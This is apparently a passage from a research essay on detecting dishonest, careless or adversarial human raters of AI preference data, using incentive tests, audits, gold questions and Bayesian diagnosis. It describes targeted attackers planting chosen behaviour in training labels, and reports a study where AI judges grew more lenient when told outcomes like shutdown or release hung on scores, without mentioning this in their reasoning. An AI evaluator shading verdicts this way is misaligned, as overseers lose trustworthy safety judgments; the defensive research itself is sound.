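A voter paid by a competitor to mark down a company's models has no reason to continue once the payments stop, but a voter who sincerely dislikes the models still has a reason to mark them down. So a developer may learn more by changing what raters stand to gain than by collecting more labels under the same conditions.

A rater's *stake* is what they gain or lose from the result, such as a bonus if a certain model wins. Their *influence* is how far their labels affect the result. A rater needs both to have a reason to steer the result, so removing either should make a steering rater's labels more honest. A careless rater's random choices and a dissenter's preferences shouldn't depend on either.

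*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea for users of recommendation systems. In its model, a naive user responds to each song or video in the way that is most satisfying at that moment, while a strategic user chooses the responses that give the most total satisfaction over all future rounds. Only the strategic user's behaviour depends on what they believe about the algorithm and on how long they expect to use it. A researcher can therefore detect strategic behaviour by changing those beliefs, without knowing anyone's true preferences.

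### How a steering rater should label, in theory

In Hao and Duan's model, each rater reports a probability that response A is better than B, and the developer takes a weighted average of the reports. Suppose two raters put the probability at 40% and a third puts it at 70%. With equal weights, the third rater can raise the average from 50% to 60% by reporting 100%.

How much a rater exaggerates should depend on their weight. If the developer gives the third rater four times the weight of each of the others, a report of 85% brings the average to 70%. With equal weights, even a report of 100% leaves the average below 70%. An honest rater reports 70% in both cases, so if a rater's reports become more moderate as their weight grows, that is a sign of steering. Raters who can only choose A or B might instead always choose A on pairs where their honest choice would vary, which would make them look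 unusually decisive.

Hao and Duan's remedy is to change the weights over time. The developer releases the model, learns which response customers actually preferred, and multiplies each rater's weight by

1 − step × (average squared gap between report and outcome)

where the outcome is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B, and the step is a small constant. A rater who believes in a 70% chance expects a squared gap of 0.21 if they report it honestly and 0.30 if they report 100%. With a step of 0.1, the exaggerator would have only about 63% of the honest rater's weight after 50 rounds.

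The proof that raters benefit from honesty assumes that they want as much total weight as possible and expect customers to share their preference. A rater who knows that most customers disagree would keep more weight by predicting the customers' choice than by reporting their own. Hao and Duan tested the rule only on randomly generated preferences, so we don't know how real raters would react to it.

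Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about what the trained model does, rather than about how much weight they are given. Each rater labels a fixed set of pairs, and the developer uses the labels to estimate how much that rater values each feature of a response. The developer then trains the model to maximise the raters' average satisfaction.

One of the paper's examples has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response A scores ½ on both features, while response B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth.

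| First rater's labels | Total score of A | Total score of B | Model produces | First rater's real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (detail counts 1, warmth 0) | ½ + ½ = 1 | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | A | ½ |
| Pretends to dislike warmth (detail 1, warmth −1) | 0 + ½ = ½ | ¾ + 0 = ¾ | B | ¾ |

The lie raises the first rater's satisfaction from ½ to ¾ and reduces the second rater's from ½ to nothing.

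The labels would make the first rater appear to dislike warmth. Given two equally detailed responses that differ by one unit of warmth, this rater would choose the warmer one half the time when labeling honestly and, under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of the time when pretending. Someone who really disliked warmth would give the same labels, but would have no reason to change them if the developer announced that the next batch wouldn't count. About a hundred such pairs in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference.

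Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case using a feature that nobody cares about, such as the number of exclamation marks. All but one of the raters mildly prefer response A. The remaining rater gets a tiny benefit from response B, which is full of exclamation marks, and labels as if they valued exclamation marks as strongly as the method allows. This outweighs everyone else's preferences combined, so the model produces B and the other raters lose nearly everything they valued. The example depends on the developer adding up preference strengths, which a dishonest rater can overstate.

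A median is harder for one rater to move than an average. Suppose three raters' true values for warmth are 0, 1 and 1. If the first pretends theirs is −1, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33, but the median stays at 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the raters' estimated values for each feature, then choose the model that does best under cautious assumptions about the estimation error. Raters still have some incentive to lie because the estimates are imperfect, but it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per rater.

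This guarantee requires that the model can adjust each feature independently, so it could fail if, for example, more detail always meant less warmth. The paper proves that without such assumptions, with k raters, any method that makes honesty every rater's best strategy can achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case.

Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion about medians because their raters have a different goal. Each rater gains influence when the developer picks their report as the median, so the raters all converge on the same number, which may be nobody's real opinion. These identical reports would score highly on a quality check based on agreement.

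### Testing whether reviewers favour their own work

There is good laboratory evidence that people mark down rivals when they benefit from it. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), participants created artworks and reviewed each other's. There were 144 participants, according to Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Competition made the art more diverse but also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. According to Times Higher Education, participants marked down rivals to improve their own chances, and the higher rejection rate didn't raise the quality of the art displayed. A quality-control team that saw only the drop in agreement could easily have blamed carelessness.

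Reviewers who give scores can help themselves by marking everyone else down, however good their own work is. Preference labels don't allow this, since one response has to win each comparison. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) studies rankings, which have the same restriction. In its example, students rank some of each other's homework, and the teacher combines the rankings into a final order that determines the grades. To gain from lying, a student has to consider how their own homework compares with the work they're ranking.

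The test's null hypothesis is that each reviewer's ranking is independent of their own work. The test has three steps.

First, it measures how much each reviewer's ranking helped their own work:

benefit = average final position if the reviewer had ranked at random − actual final position

If a student's homework finishes 7th but would have finished 8th on average had the student submitted a random ranking, the benefit is one place. The test adds up these benefits across the class. An honest ranking may happen to help or hurt the student who submitted it, so a positive total isn't suspicious in itself.

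Next, the test shuffles the authorship, as if Ana had written Ben's homework, Ben had written Carla's and so on, leaving out any arrangement in which someone would have ranked their own work. It recalculates the total benefit for each arrangement, or for a random sample of them. If the students ignored their own work when ranking, the total for the real arrangement should be similar to the others.

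Finally, the test compares the real total with the shuffled totals. If the real total is among the highest 5%, the conclusion is that some students were manipulating their rankings.

Stelmakh and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever rule the teacher uses to combine the rankings, under two assumptions. The first is that the teacher assigns homework to reviewers at random, apart from conflicts of interest. The second is that an honest reviewer's errors and personal tastes are unrelated to their own work. This may fail in real classes, because students who do better work also tend to grade more accurately, but the false alarm rate stayed below 5% in simulations of this. The second assumption is much more doubtful for preference labels, because a rater's tastes may well be related to which model they have a stake in.

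### What 55 students learned to do

In a study of how people manipulate rankings, 55 students on a graduate AI course played a five-round game. In each round, a student received a secret value from 1 to 20, saw the values of four other players and ranked those players. Students were told to manipulate the ranking to improve their own final position. The other players were truthful bots in the first four rounds and students who were also manipulating in the fifth. After each of the first four rounds, students found out whether their strategy was better than a random ranking, and after the second they also got a hint about the rules.

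Suppose a player has the value 10 and must rank players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2. The "Reverse" strategy gives 2, 7, 12, 16. The "Distance" strategy puts the closest competitors last and gives 2, 16, 7, 12. Against honest opponents, Distance helps the player whatever their own value, while Reverse brings no gain on average.

The table shows how the students' strategies changed, and how often the test detected manipulation when the researchers applied it to random groups of 20 students:

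| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students using Reverse | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| Students using Distance | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Detection with impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Detection without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The strategy percentages leave out students whose strategy the researchers couldn't classify, including 18 of the 55 in the last round.

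Half the classified students began with Reverse, a strategy that doesn't work, even though their only task was to manipulate. The test can't detect Reverse because the strategy doesn't depend on the player's own value or improve their position on average, so detection improved as the students got better at manipulating.

The large gap between the last two rows comes from how the test measures benefit. With impartial rankings, such as a teacher's, it calculates how much a student's ranking would have helped if everyone else had been honest. This matches what the students were trying to do, because they were playing against honest bots. Without impartial rankings, the test uses the other students' rankings, which were also dishonest. A strategy that works well against honest people may achieve nothing in such a group, so the test detects no benefit. Its detection rate in rounds 2 and 4 was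 below the 5% that a test would achieve by raising alarms at random.

Stelmakh and colleagues attribute the 9% in the fifth round mainly to bad luck. In each round they used only one assignment of players to reviewers, and some assignments leave most players with no way to improve their position. When they simulated 1,000 assignments with the same mix of strategies, the test with impartial rankings detected manipulation more often than chance in every round. The 100% in the fourth round also comes from a single assignment, so it probably overstates how well the test usually works.

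Almost everyone in the game cheated, as instructed, which made manipulation easier to detect. Detection would be much harder in a team where only three of a hundred raters were steering the outcome. The test also gives a single result for the whole group, so it can't identify the manipulators. This protects individuals from false accusations, and the result can still help a developer decide whether to change the rules.

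### Influence changes honest people's answers too

The simplest way to apply this idea to AI training would be to tell some raters that their answers will train a model and others that they won't. But experiments show that people change their behaviour when they think an AI is learning from them, even if they have nothing to gain.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, with 213 participants, those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. They gave up some of their own bonus to do so, perhaps because they expected to play against the same AI later.

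The second experiment separated the effect of influencing the AI from the effect of having a personal stake in it. Some participants expected to face the AI they had trained, while others knew that only other people would face it. Influencing the AI led both groups to reject more unfair offers than the control group, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The immediate bonus was only 5% of the earnings from one round, though, and larger sums might have changed the result.

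A follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), used a version of the game in which accepting unfair offers would maximise both current and future rewards. People who were training the AI still rejected them. A test that varied only influence would have flagged these people as strategic, although they acted against their own financial interest.

People also adapt their feedback to help an algorithm learn their preferences. Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told some participants that the algorithm would focus on likes and dislikes, and others that it would focus on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Both groups heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, so the difference was due to the instructions. Behaviour also changed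 when participants expected personal recommendations at the end. The researchers take this as evidence that participants weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

Clicking "like" more often on songs one likes isn't dishonest. But in a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they had behaved strategically on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they enjoyed to avoid getting too much of it. Chatbot users may also be strategic when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If their clicks change after a company announces that it trains on this feedback, users could be expressing themselves more clearly or trying to mislead the system.

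Telling raters how a developer will use their labels can also change which label they honestly think is best. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed their preferences. For example, a rater might prefer a short but dangerous route for an expert driver and a longer, safer one for a clumsy driver. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that use training and extra on-screen information to move people's preferences towards a chosen model of how they should judge. A test that varies the stakes should therefore keep the rest of the instructions identical.

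### AI raters can react to stakes in the wrong direction

AI judges also give different verdicts when the stated consequences change. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) asked three AI models to judge whether the same 1,520 responses were safe. Only one sentence in the instructions varied. It said that the evaluated model would be retrained or permanently shut down if it scored low, that it would be released to millions of users if it scored high, or nothing about consequences.

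The largest change was in how a small version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses. It flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe when the instructions mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when the instructions said that high scores would lead to release. The researchers had predicted that the prospect of release would make judges stricter. An evaluator that cared about the public would have been more careful, so the change doesn't look like a reasoned response to the stakes.

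Of the 72 comparisons, 58 showed more leniency or no change. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, but they count "no change" as leniency and treat comparisons that share a baseline as independent, so the evidence is weaker than their calculation suggests. The larger shifts are still mostly towards leniency.

A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so asking an AI rater to explain its verdicts might not reveal such a bias. The experiment also suggests that a developer should check the direction of any change, because labels that change with the stakes but don't move towards the rater's interest are poor evidence of steering.

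### Shuffling known stakes and assigning new ones

To apply the Stelmakh test to preference labels, a developer needs to know what each rater has a stake in. It might know which AI company a volunteer works for, or that a rater answering questions about tenants' rights is a landlord. It also knows about any bonuses it pays.

Suppose employees of several AI companies vote on a leaderboard and declare their employers. The developer counts how often they vote for their own company's model, then repeatedly shuffles the employers among the voters and recounts. If the real count is higher than in 95% of the shuffles, that is evidence that votes are related to employment. For a fair comparison, the platform must randomly choose which models each voter sees.

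However, this wouldn't prove that anyone lied. People may join a company because they like its products, and those who helped design a model's style probably like that style. Such preferences violate the second assumption of the Stelmakh test, and collecting more votes won't fix that.

The developer can solve this problem by assigning the stakes at random. Suppose raters compare responses from two models, with the names Blue and Green visible. For each rater, the developer tosses a coin to decide which model's victory earns the rater a bonus. The next table gives invented results for different kinds of rater:

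| Rater | Chooses Blue when Blue earns the bonus | Chooses Blue when Green earns the bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Sincerely prefers Blue | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Has no preference but follows the bonus | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Prefers Blue and also follows the bonus | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Secretly works for Blue's maker | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

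Taking the difference between the two conditions cancels out sincere preferences, because the coin toss gives people who like Blue an equal chance of either bonus. A 90% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points requires about 125 labels in each condition, and a difference of 5 points requires about 2,100. A team can supply that many labels more easily than one person can, so this test, like the Stelmakh test, works best for a group.

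Unlike the Stelmakh test, this one can detect lies that don't help the liar, as long as the lies depend on which model earns the bonus. Adding a third group with no bonus would help catch people whose labels change when there is a bonus, but in the same way whichever model earns it, like the students who reversed every ranking.

The bonus creates a reason to lie that may not have existed before, so the test measures how easily money sways raters and provides little evidence of whether they were already lying. The developer should keep the labels from this test out of the training data. The developer could also vary an existing incentive, for example by removing a bonus for agreeing with colleagues for a random half of the team. Raters who had been hiding honest disagreement might then disagree more.

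The developer could also vary how much weight raters' labels carry, a test that follows directly from Hao and Duan's model. It could tell a random half of the raters that their labels count four times as much as usual. If raters give probabilities or scores, those trying to steer the result should exaggerate less when their labels carry more weight. The prediction is less clear when raters choose between A and B, because a larger weight also makes each lie more effective.

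Testing the same rater with and without a stake can hide the stake's effect on their labels. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, invited participants back for a second session and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept behaving as if they were still training it. If steering also becomes a habit, a rater's labels might not change when the stake is removed, and the developer would wrongly conclude that they were sincere. Comparing raters who have a stake with different raters who don't, all in their first session, avoids this problem.

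### Comparing audited and unaudited work

To find out whether a rater is saving effort or can't do better, a developer can choose some batches at random and announce that experts will check every label in them, with a penalty for errors, and that nobody will check the other batches. A secret audit wouldn't work because it gives raters no reason to change.

The developer needs to measure quality in the same way in both kinds of batch, for instance with the same number of hidden gold questions. Suppose the effort-saver raises their commitment level from 0.4 to 0.9 when they expect an audit:

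| Rater | Correct without an audit | Correct with an announced audit | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 100% | 100% | None |
| Effort-saver | 70% | 95% | More checks, or better pay for careful work |
| Exhausted rater | 70% | 70% | Shorter shifts |
| Rater who lacks expertise | 70% | 70% | Training or different work |

With 50 gold questions in each condition, the developer would detect the effort-saver's improvement about 94% of the time. The audit doesn't separate an exhausted rater from one who lacks expertise, but the first should do better at the start of a shift and the second on familiar subjects. A tired person may also concentrate for a short time, so the audited batches should be long enough for that to wear off.

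The developer can test whether raters are saving effort by varying the chance of an audit. Suppose guessing instead of reading a pair saves a rater effort worth 5 cents, and an error that the audit catches costs them $1. A rater who guesses on a clear pair is wrong half the time, so if the chance of an audit is q, the expected penalty for guessing is q × ½ × $1. This equals 5 cents when q is 10%, so the rater does better by guessing when q is lower and by reading when it is higher. Raters value their effort differently, so a team's accuracy would probably rise gradually as the audit rate increased. If accuracy hardly changes between a 1% and a 50% audit rate, effort-saving is unlikely to be the main problem.

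Steering raters may also label more accurately when they expect an audit, but they should improve mainly on pairs where a rival of their favourite clearly gave the better response. Effort-savers should improve most on long and difficult pairs, whoever wrote the responses.

An audit can also change the labels of raters who honestly disagree with the majority. If it compares labels with an expert's taste, these raters have a reason to report the expert's preferences instead of their own. Their labels would then move towards the majority on the pairs where they normally disagree, much like a steering rater's. Limiting the audit to factual errors and broken instructions avoids most of this pressure. The developer can also tell raters in advance that they won't lose money for disagreeing about tone or style.

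### Sincere bias and attackers who ignore the bonus

Even when a stake is randomly assigned, labels that follow it don't show that the rater is deliberately lying. Someone who earns a bonus when Blue wins may look harder for Blue's strengths and honestly come to prefer its answers. The labels follow the rater's interests either way, and removing the bonus should help. But a developer who is considering dismissing the rater needs to know whether the rater lied, and can't tell from the size of the difference between the two conditions.

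An attacker may not respond to the developer's incentives. If a competitor is paying a rater $5,000 to damage a model, a $20 bonus for honest work is unlikely to change the rater's choices. Like the last rater in the table of bonuses, they would choose the same responses whichever model earned the bonus, so they would look like a sincere person with strong preferences.

Varying an attacker's influence might work better. A careful attacker should label honestly in a batch they know the developer won't use, because false labels there would achieve nothing and could expose the attacker. The developer could compare that batch with one that does count. However, the comparison would need enough pairs on the attacker's chosen theme, and Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that some honest people would change their answers too.

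Neither a saboteur who enjoys causing trouble nor a script that inverts every label would label differently in response to announced changes in bonuses, weights or audits. Labels that stay the same in all these tests therefore show only that the rater doesn't respond to the particular incentives the developer varied.

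## Combining the signals in a diagnosis

A paid attacker who ignores bonuses and a sincere dissenter can give the same labels in every test of incentives. To tell them apart, a developer has to combine several signals and consider how common each kind of rater is. If one rater in a hundred is an attacker, evidence that is ten times as likely to be seen with an attacker as with any other rater raises the probability of an attack from 1% to only about 9%.

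### How common is bad feedback?

Carelessness is the best measured kind of bad feedback, but the rates vary widely. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models work out whether "they" means one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers (56%). With so few people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 70%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. Xu and Malkin's more recent estimates, described earlier, ran from 8% on one platform to 84% on another. A developer therefore needs a rate for its own platform and kind of task.

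Press reports suggest that the problem can be serious in commercial projects, but they don't give a rate. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. According to internal documents, contributors flooded a project for Google with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish and AI-generated reasoning. A former manager recalled that the company once "dumped 800 spammers" into one team. We don't know how many honest people worked on the project, or how much of the work was preference labelling. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a similar complaint on Reddit from a worker on Outlier, one of Scale AI's platforms, about people trying to cheat the system.

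Honest dissent is probably much more common than sabotage. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between four responses to everyday prompts. The responses expressed contrasting values, such as religious and secular ones. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The survey doesn't show what share of raters would dissent on an ordinary dataset, where the responses differ less.

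The best evidence from open platforms is on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released to the American public in 2022. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. A follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), used an automatic safety classifier to sort conversations and put around 30% of participants in the adversarial or toxic group.

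These are rates of bad behaviour in conversation, which turns out to be a poor guide to bad feedback. Users could also mark the chatbot's messages with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of the same messages. The table shows how many the crowdworkers considered good:

| User's reaction to the chatbot's message | Good, in standard conversations | Good, in adversarial conversations |
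|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked it as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

The messages that the adversarial users liked were slightly better than the ones they ignored, and the messages they disliked were much worse. If these users had mostly inverted their feedback, the messages they liked would have been worse than the ones they ignored. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this group's feedback may be genuine. Someone who insults a chatbot can still rate it fairly honestly, although these averages don't rule out a few real saboteurs.

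None of these figures measures how many raters steer the results or plant chosen behaviour. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* includes Arena's January 2025 statement that it knew of no manipulation attempts, but that doesn't provide a rate either. A developer has to guess both rates and should check whether different guesses change the diagnosis.

### Six raters and seven signals

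The next table lists the expected results of the seven signals for the six imaginary raters. As before, it assumes clear pairs and settled opinions. Each gold score is for questions that avoid the topics on which a rater dissents or lies, followed in brackets by the score with those topics included.

| Rater | Gold score | Repeats that match | Cycles | Agreement with the careful rater | Timing | Where disagreements fall | Response to stakes |
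|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | Normal | None | None |
| Careless rater (η = 0.4) | 70% | 58–70% | 21% | 70% | Often too fast to have read the text | Across all topics | Improves under an announced audit, if the cause is effort-saving |
| Dissenter | 100% (80%) | 100% | 0% | 80% | Normal | Certain topics or styles, shared with like-minded people | None, unless an audit penalises taste |
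| Steering rater | 100% (at least 90%) | 100% | 0% | at least 90% | Normal, or fast on a rival's responses | Pairs involving a rival | More honest when the stake goes |
| Inverter | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Normal or slightly slow | Everywhere | Usually none |
| Targeted attacker | 100% (at least 95%) | 100% | 0% | at least 95% | Normal | The chosen theme, shared with the attacker's other accounts | Ignores bonuses, but may label honestly when labels don't count |

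The dissenter, the steering rater and the targeted attacker differ mainly in the last two columns.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a rater gets 20 out of 20 gold questions right and gives the same answer as before on all 20 repeated questions. They agree with their colleagues almost everywhere, but on pairs about medicines they go against the majority 40 times out of 50. The gold questions didn't cover medicines.

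We start with a prior, which is a guess at how common each explanation is before we see any evidence. As an invented example, a team of 1,000 raters might have 600 careful people who share the majority's tastes, 200 careless raters, 180 dissenters, 10 steering raters, 5 inverters and 5 targeted attackers.

A careless rater has a 70% chance of getting each gold question right, so the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. On average, only 0.16 of the 200 careless raters would remain. Also requiring a perfect record on repeats reduces this to almost zero. The inverters fail every gold question. The other four groups pass both tests, so the ratio of dissenters to steering raters to attackers is still 180 to 10 to 5.

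The disagreement about medicines rules out the 600 careful raters, who by assumption share the majority's view. It is also more evidence against carelessness, because even a rater who guessed on every medical pair would disagree with the majority on 40 or more of the 50 only about once in 80,000 tries.

We also need to know how often the remaining groups would produce such a narrow pattern. Many dissenters object to something broad, such as long answers, so suppose only a fifth of them disagree on a single theme. Suppose half the steering raters and all the targeted attackers do. That leaves 36 dissenters, 5 steering raters and 5 attackers, so the probability of honest dissent is 36 out of 46, or 78%.

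The developer can now run two more tests. In the stakes test, it announces that the next 50 pairs about medicines won't count, and checks whether the rater's labels move towards the majority. Suppose they do for 70% of steering raters, half the attackers and 10% of dissenters, since even honest people sometimes change their answers when they think nobody will use them. In the coordination check, the developer looks for other accounts that share an origin with the rater's or give suspiciously similar labels on unrelated close pairs. Suppose it finds such links for 20% of steering raters, half the attackers and 2% of dissenters.

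We update the diagnosis by multiplying the number remaining in each group by that group's chance of producing the result. For example, if the labels change in the stakes test, 3.6 dissenters, 3.5 steering raters and 2.5 attackers remain.

| Result | Dissent | Steering | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either test | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Labels move when they don't count | 38% | 36% | 26% |
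| Labels stay the same | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Linked accounts found | 17% | 24% | 59% |
| No linked accounts found | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Labels move and linked accounts found | 4% | 35% | 62% |
| Labels stay the same and no links found | 93% | 4% | 4% |

(Percentages are rounded, so some rows add up to 101%.)

Finding linked accounts changes the odds most, because it is 25 times as likely for an attacker as for a dissenter. Not finding any is much weaker evidence, because the check misses half of attackers. Even when both tests suggest bad intent, they leave considerable doubt about whether the rater is steering or attacking.

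The diagnosis also depends heavily on the prior. If the original team had 50 attackers instead of 5, the same record would mean a 55% chance of attack and a 40% chance of dissent before either extra test. A platform that anyone can join might reasonably assume a higher share of attackers than a company that interviews its raters, but its figure would still be a guess.

### Signals with the same cause

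The calculation multiplied the probabilities for gold questions and repeats, which is only correct if a rater's attention varies independently from pair to pair. The careless rater might instead read every pair in 40% of sessions and none in the rest. If all the tests fall in one session, that rater has a 40% chance of passing them all, however many there are, so 80 out of 200 such raters would get perfect scores. If the developer spreads the tests over five sessions, only about 1% of these raters would be attentive in all five.

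Wrongly assuming that tests are independent can also make a careful rater look careless. Suppose gold questions, repeats and response times each wrongly flag 5% of careful raters and correctly flag 90% of careless ones. A careless rater is 18 times as likely as a careful one to be flagged by any one test. If the tests were independent, a careless rater would be 18³, or about 5,800, times as likely to be flagged by all three, so three flags would seem to be conclusive evidence of carelessness.

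But suppose most of the false alarms have one cause, such as illness. In any given week, 3% of careful raters are ill and fail all three tests. The rest fail each test 2% of the time by chance, so the false alarm rate is still about 5% per test. All three tests flag about 3% of careful raters, compared with 73% of careless raters. Three flags are only about 24 times as likely for a careless rater as for a careful one, which is hardly stronger evidence than one flag.

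Testing again in a different week would help more than adding a fourth test in the same week. The coordination check is useful partly because illness doesn't cause two accounts to register together.

### False alarms in a large team

Suppose 1% of 1,000 raters are adversarial, and a test catches 80% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 8 of the 10 adversarial raters but also flags about 50 of the 990 others, so only about one flagged rater in seven is adversarial. For half the flagged raters to be adversarial, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.8%.

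A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the people already flagged, would leave about 6 adversarial raters and 2 or 3 innocent ones. This works only if the innocent raters fail the two tests for unrelated reasons. If both tests flag people with unusual tastes, the 50 dissenters will fail again and the developer will mistakenly feel more confident. The second test also misses some attackers, so the two tests together miss nearly 4 of the original 10.

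### Which tests to run first

The cheapest tests need no extra labels because they use records the developer already has. These tests examine response times, cycles, agreement and the breakdown of disagreements by topic. Their results aren't enough to justify dismissing anyone, but they help the developer decide what to investigate.

Gold questions and repeats come next. At 50 cents a label, 20 of each cost $20 per rater, or $20,000 for the whole team. Testing every rater is worth the money because carelessness is common and these tests detect it well.

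Only raters whose records remain unexplained should go on to later tests. A coordination check needs no new labels, but it takes staff time and access to account data, which raises privacy questions. The stakes test in the worked example costs $25 per rater for 50 labels that the developer can't use. Running it on the whole team would cost $25,000, compared with $1,150 for the 46 raters who fit the pattern. An expert audit of a few hundred labels usually costs even more and wouldn't reveal anyone's motive.

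I would run the coordination check before the stakes test even if both took the same effort, because the stakes test involves announcing that some labels won't count, which may warn a coordinated group. I would also ask the rater about the disputed pairs. A pharmacist who marks down confident medical advice can probably give good reasons for it, though a liar can prepare reasons too. The answer may also show that the rater simply misunderstood the instructions.

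A test is worth running only if its result could change what the developer does. If five other people can relabel the 50 medical pairs for $125, the developer may prefer to do that without determining the motive behind the bad labels. But relabelling won't help if an attacker has tampered with the responses.

### How combined tests work in practice

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) combined several signals to check people's ratings of how harmful AI-generated images were. Each rater saw about 50 images and five harmless test images, such as a photograph of a dog. The researchers automatically flagged raters who failed the test images, finished in under 20 minutes, wrote fewer than two comments, gave inconsistent answers, or chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. They then read each flagged rater's answers before deciding whether to keep the rater. They checked whether mistakes on the test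 images were reasonable, and could keep a rater who had written thoughtful comments.

The last flag was necessary because someone who marks every image as harmless passes all the attention checks and is perfectly consistent, but it could also catch people who sincerely find little to object to. In the final data, White raters gave an average harm score of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 4, and Black raters gave 1.2, so the flag may well have sent some groups to review more often than others. This makes the manual review particularly important.

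Signals can also conflict. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), candidates labelled German TikTok comments about immigrants. The researchers rejected one candidate for failing one of three attention checks. A careful person with 95% accuracy would miss at least one of three checks 14% of the time, so this was weak evidence of carelessness. They rejected another who passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. That candidate might have been careless about the difficult question, or might have had a different idea of what counts as negative. Showing the candidate some of the comments again would have helped distinguish these explanations.

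Neither team knew its raters' real intentions, so we can't calculate how often the decisions were right. Ju and colleagues come closer with a simulation. They assigned real messages, which crowdworkers had already labelled as safe or unsafe, to imaginary users who provided about ten each. Half the users were honest and half were trolls of a known type. A filter trained a classifier on some of the labels and used it to predict the rest. It discarded every label from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, then discarded the remaining users' individual labels that disagreed. The researchers judged the result by the error rate of a new classifier trained on the labels that were left:

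| Simulated trolls | Bad labels caught | Removed labels that were bad | Final error without the filter | Final error with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse most labels | 83% | 54% | 31% | 12% |
| Label most messages at random | 86% | 46% | 16% | 8% |
| Mark everything safe | 96% | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| Submit only disguised unsafe messages and mark them safe | 63% | 68% | 21% | 28% |
| None (all users honest) | – | – | 4% | 5% |

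The filter greatly reduced the damage from the first three types, but it couldn't diagnose them. It caught bad labels from saboteurs and lazy users at almost the same rate. Many of the labels it removed were good, and when every user was honest, it made the classifier slightly worse.

The fourth type most resembles a targeted attacker, and the filter did more harm than good against it. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the disguised messages. Removing the false labels then leaves the classifier with no examples of these messages to learn from, so the developer also needs honest labels on the same theme.

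The simulation tests only one signal, disagreement with a classifier, combined across each user's labels. It doesn't include dissenters, and it uses safety labels, which have clearer answers than most preferences. A better experiment would pay real people to be careless, to promote a model or to plant a behaviour, mix them with sincere raters who disagree, and run all seven tests on everyone. Even then, people acting on instructions might behave differently from real attackers.

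The gains were smaller on real feedback. Xu and colleagues applied a similar user-level filter to 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which raised the resulting reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on only 22,928 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%. This comparison favours the crowdworkers, because the test labels also came from crowdworkers, but it suggests that collecting some better labels can help more than filtering bad ones.

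### Raters who change or adapt

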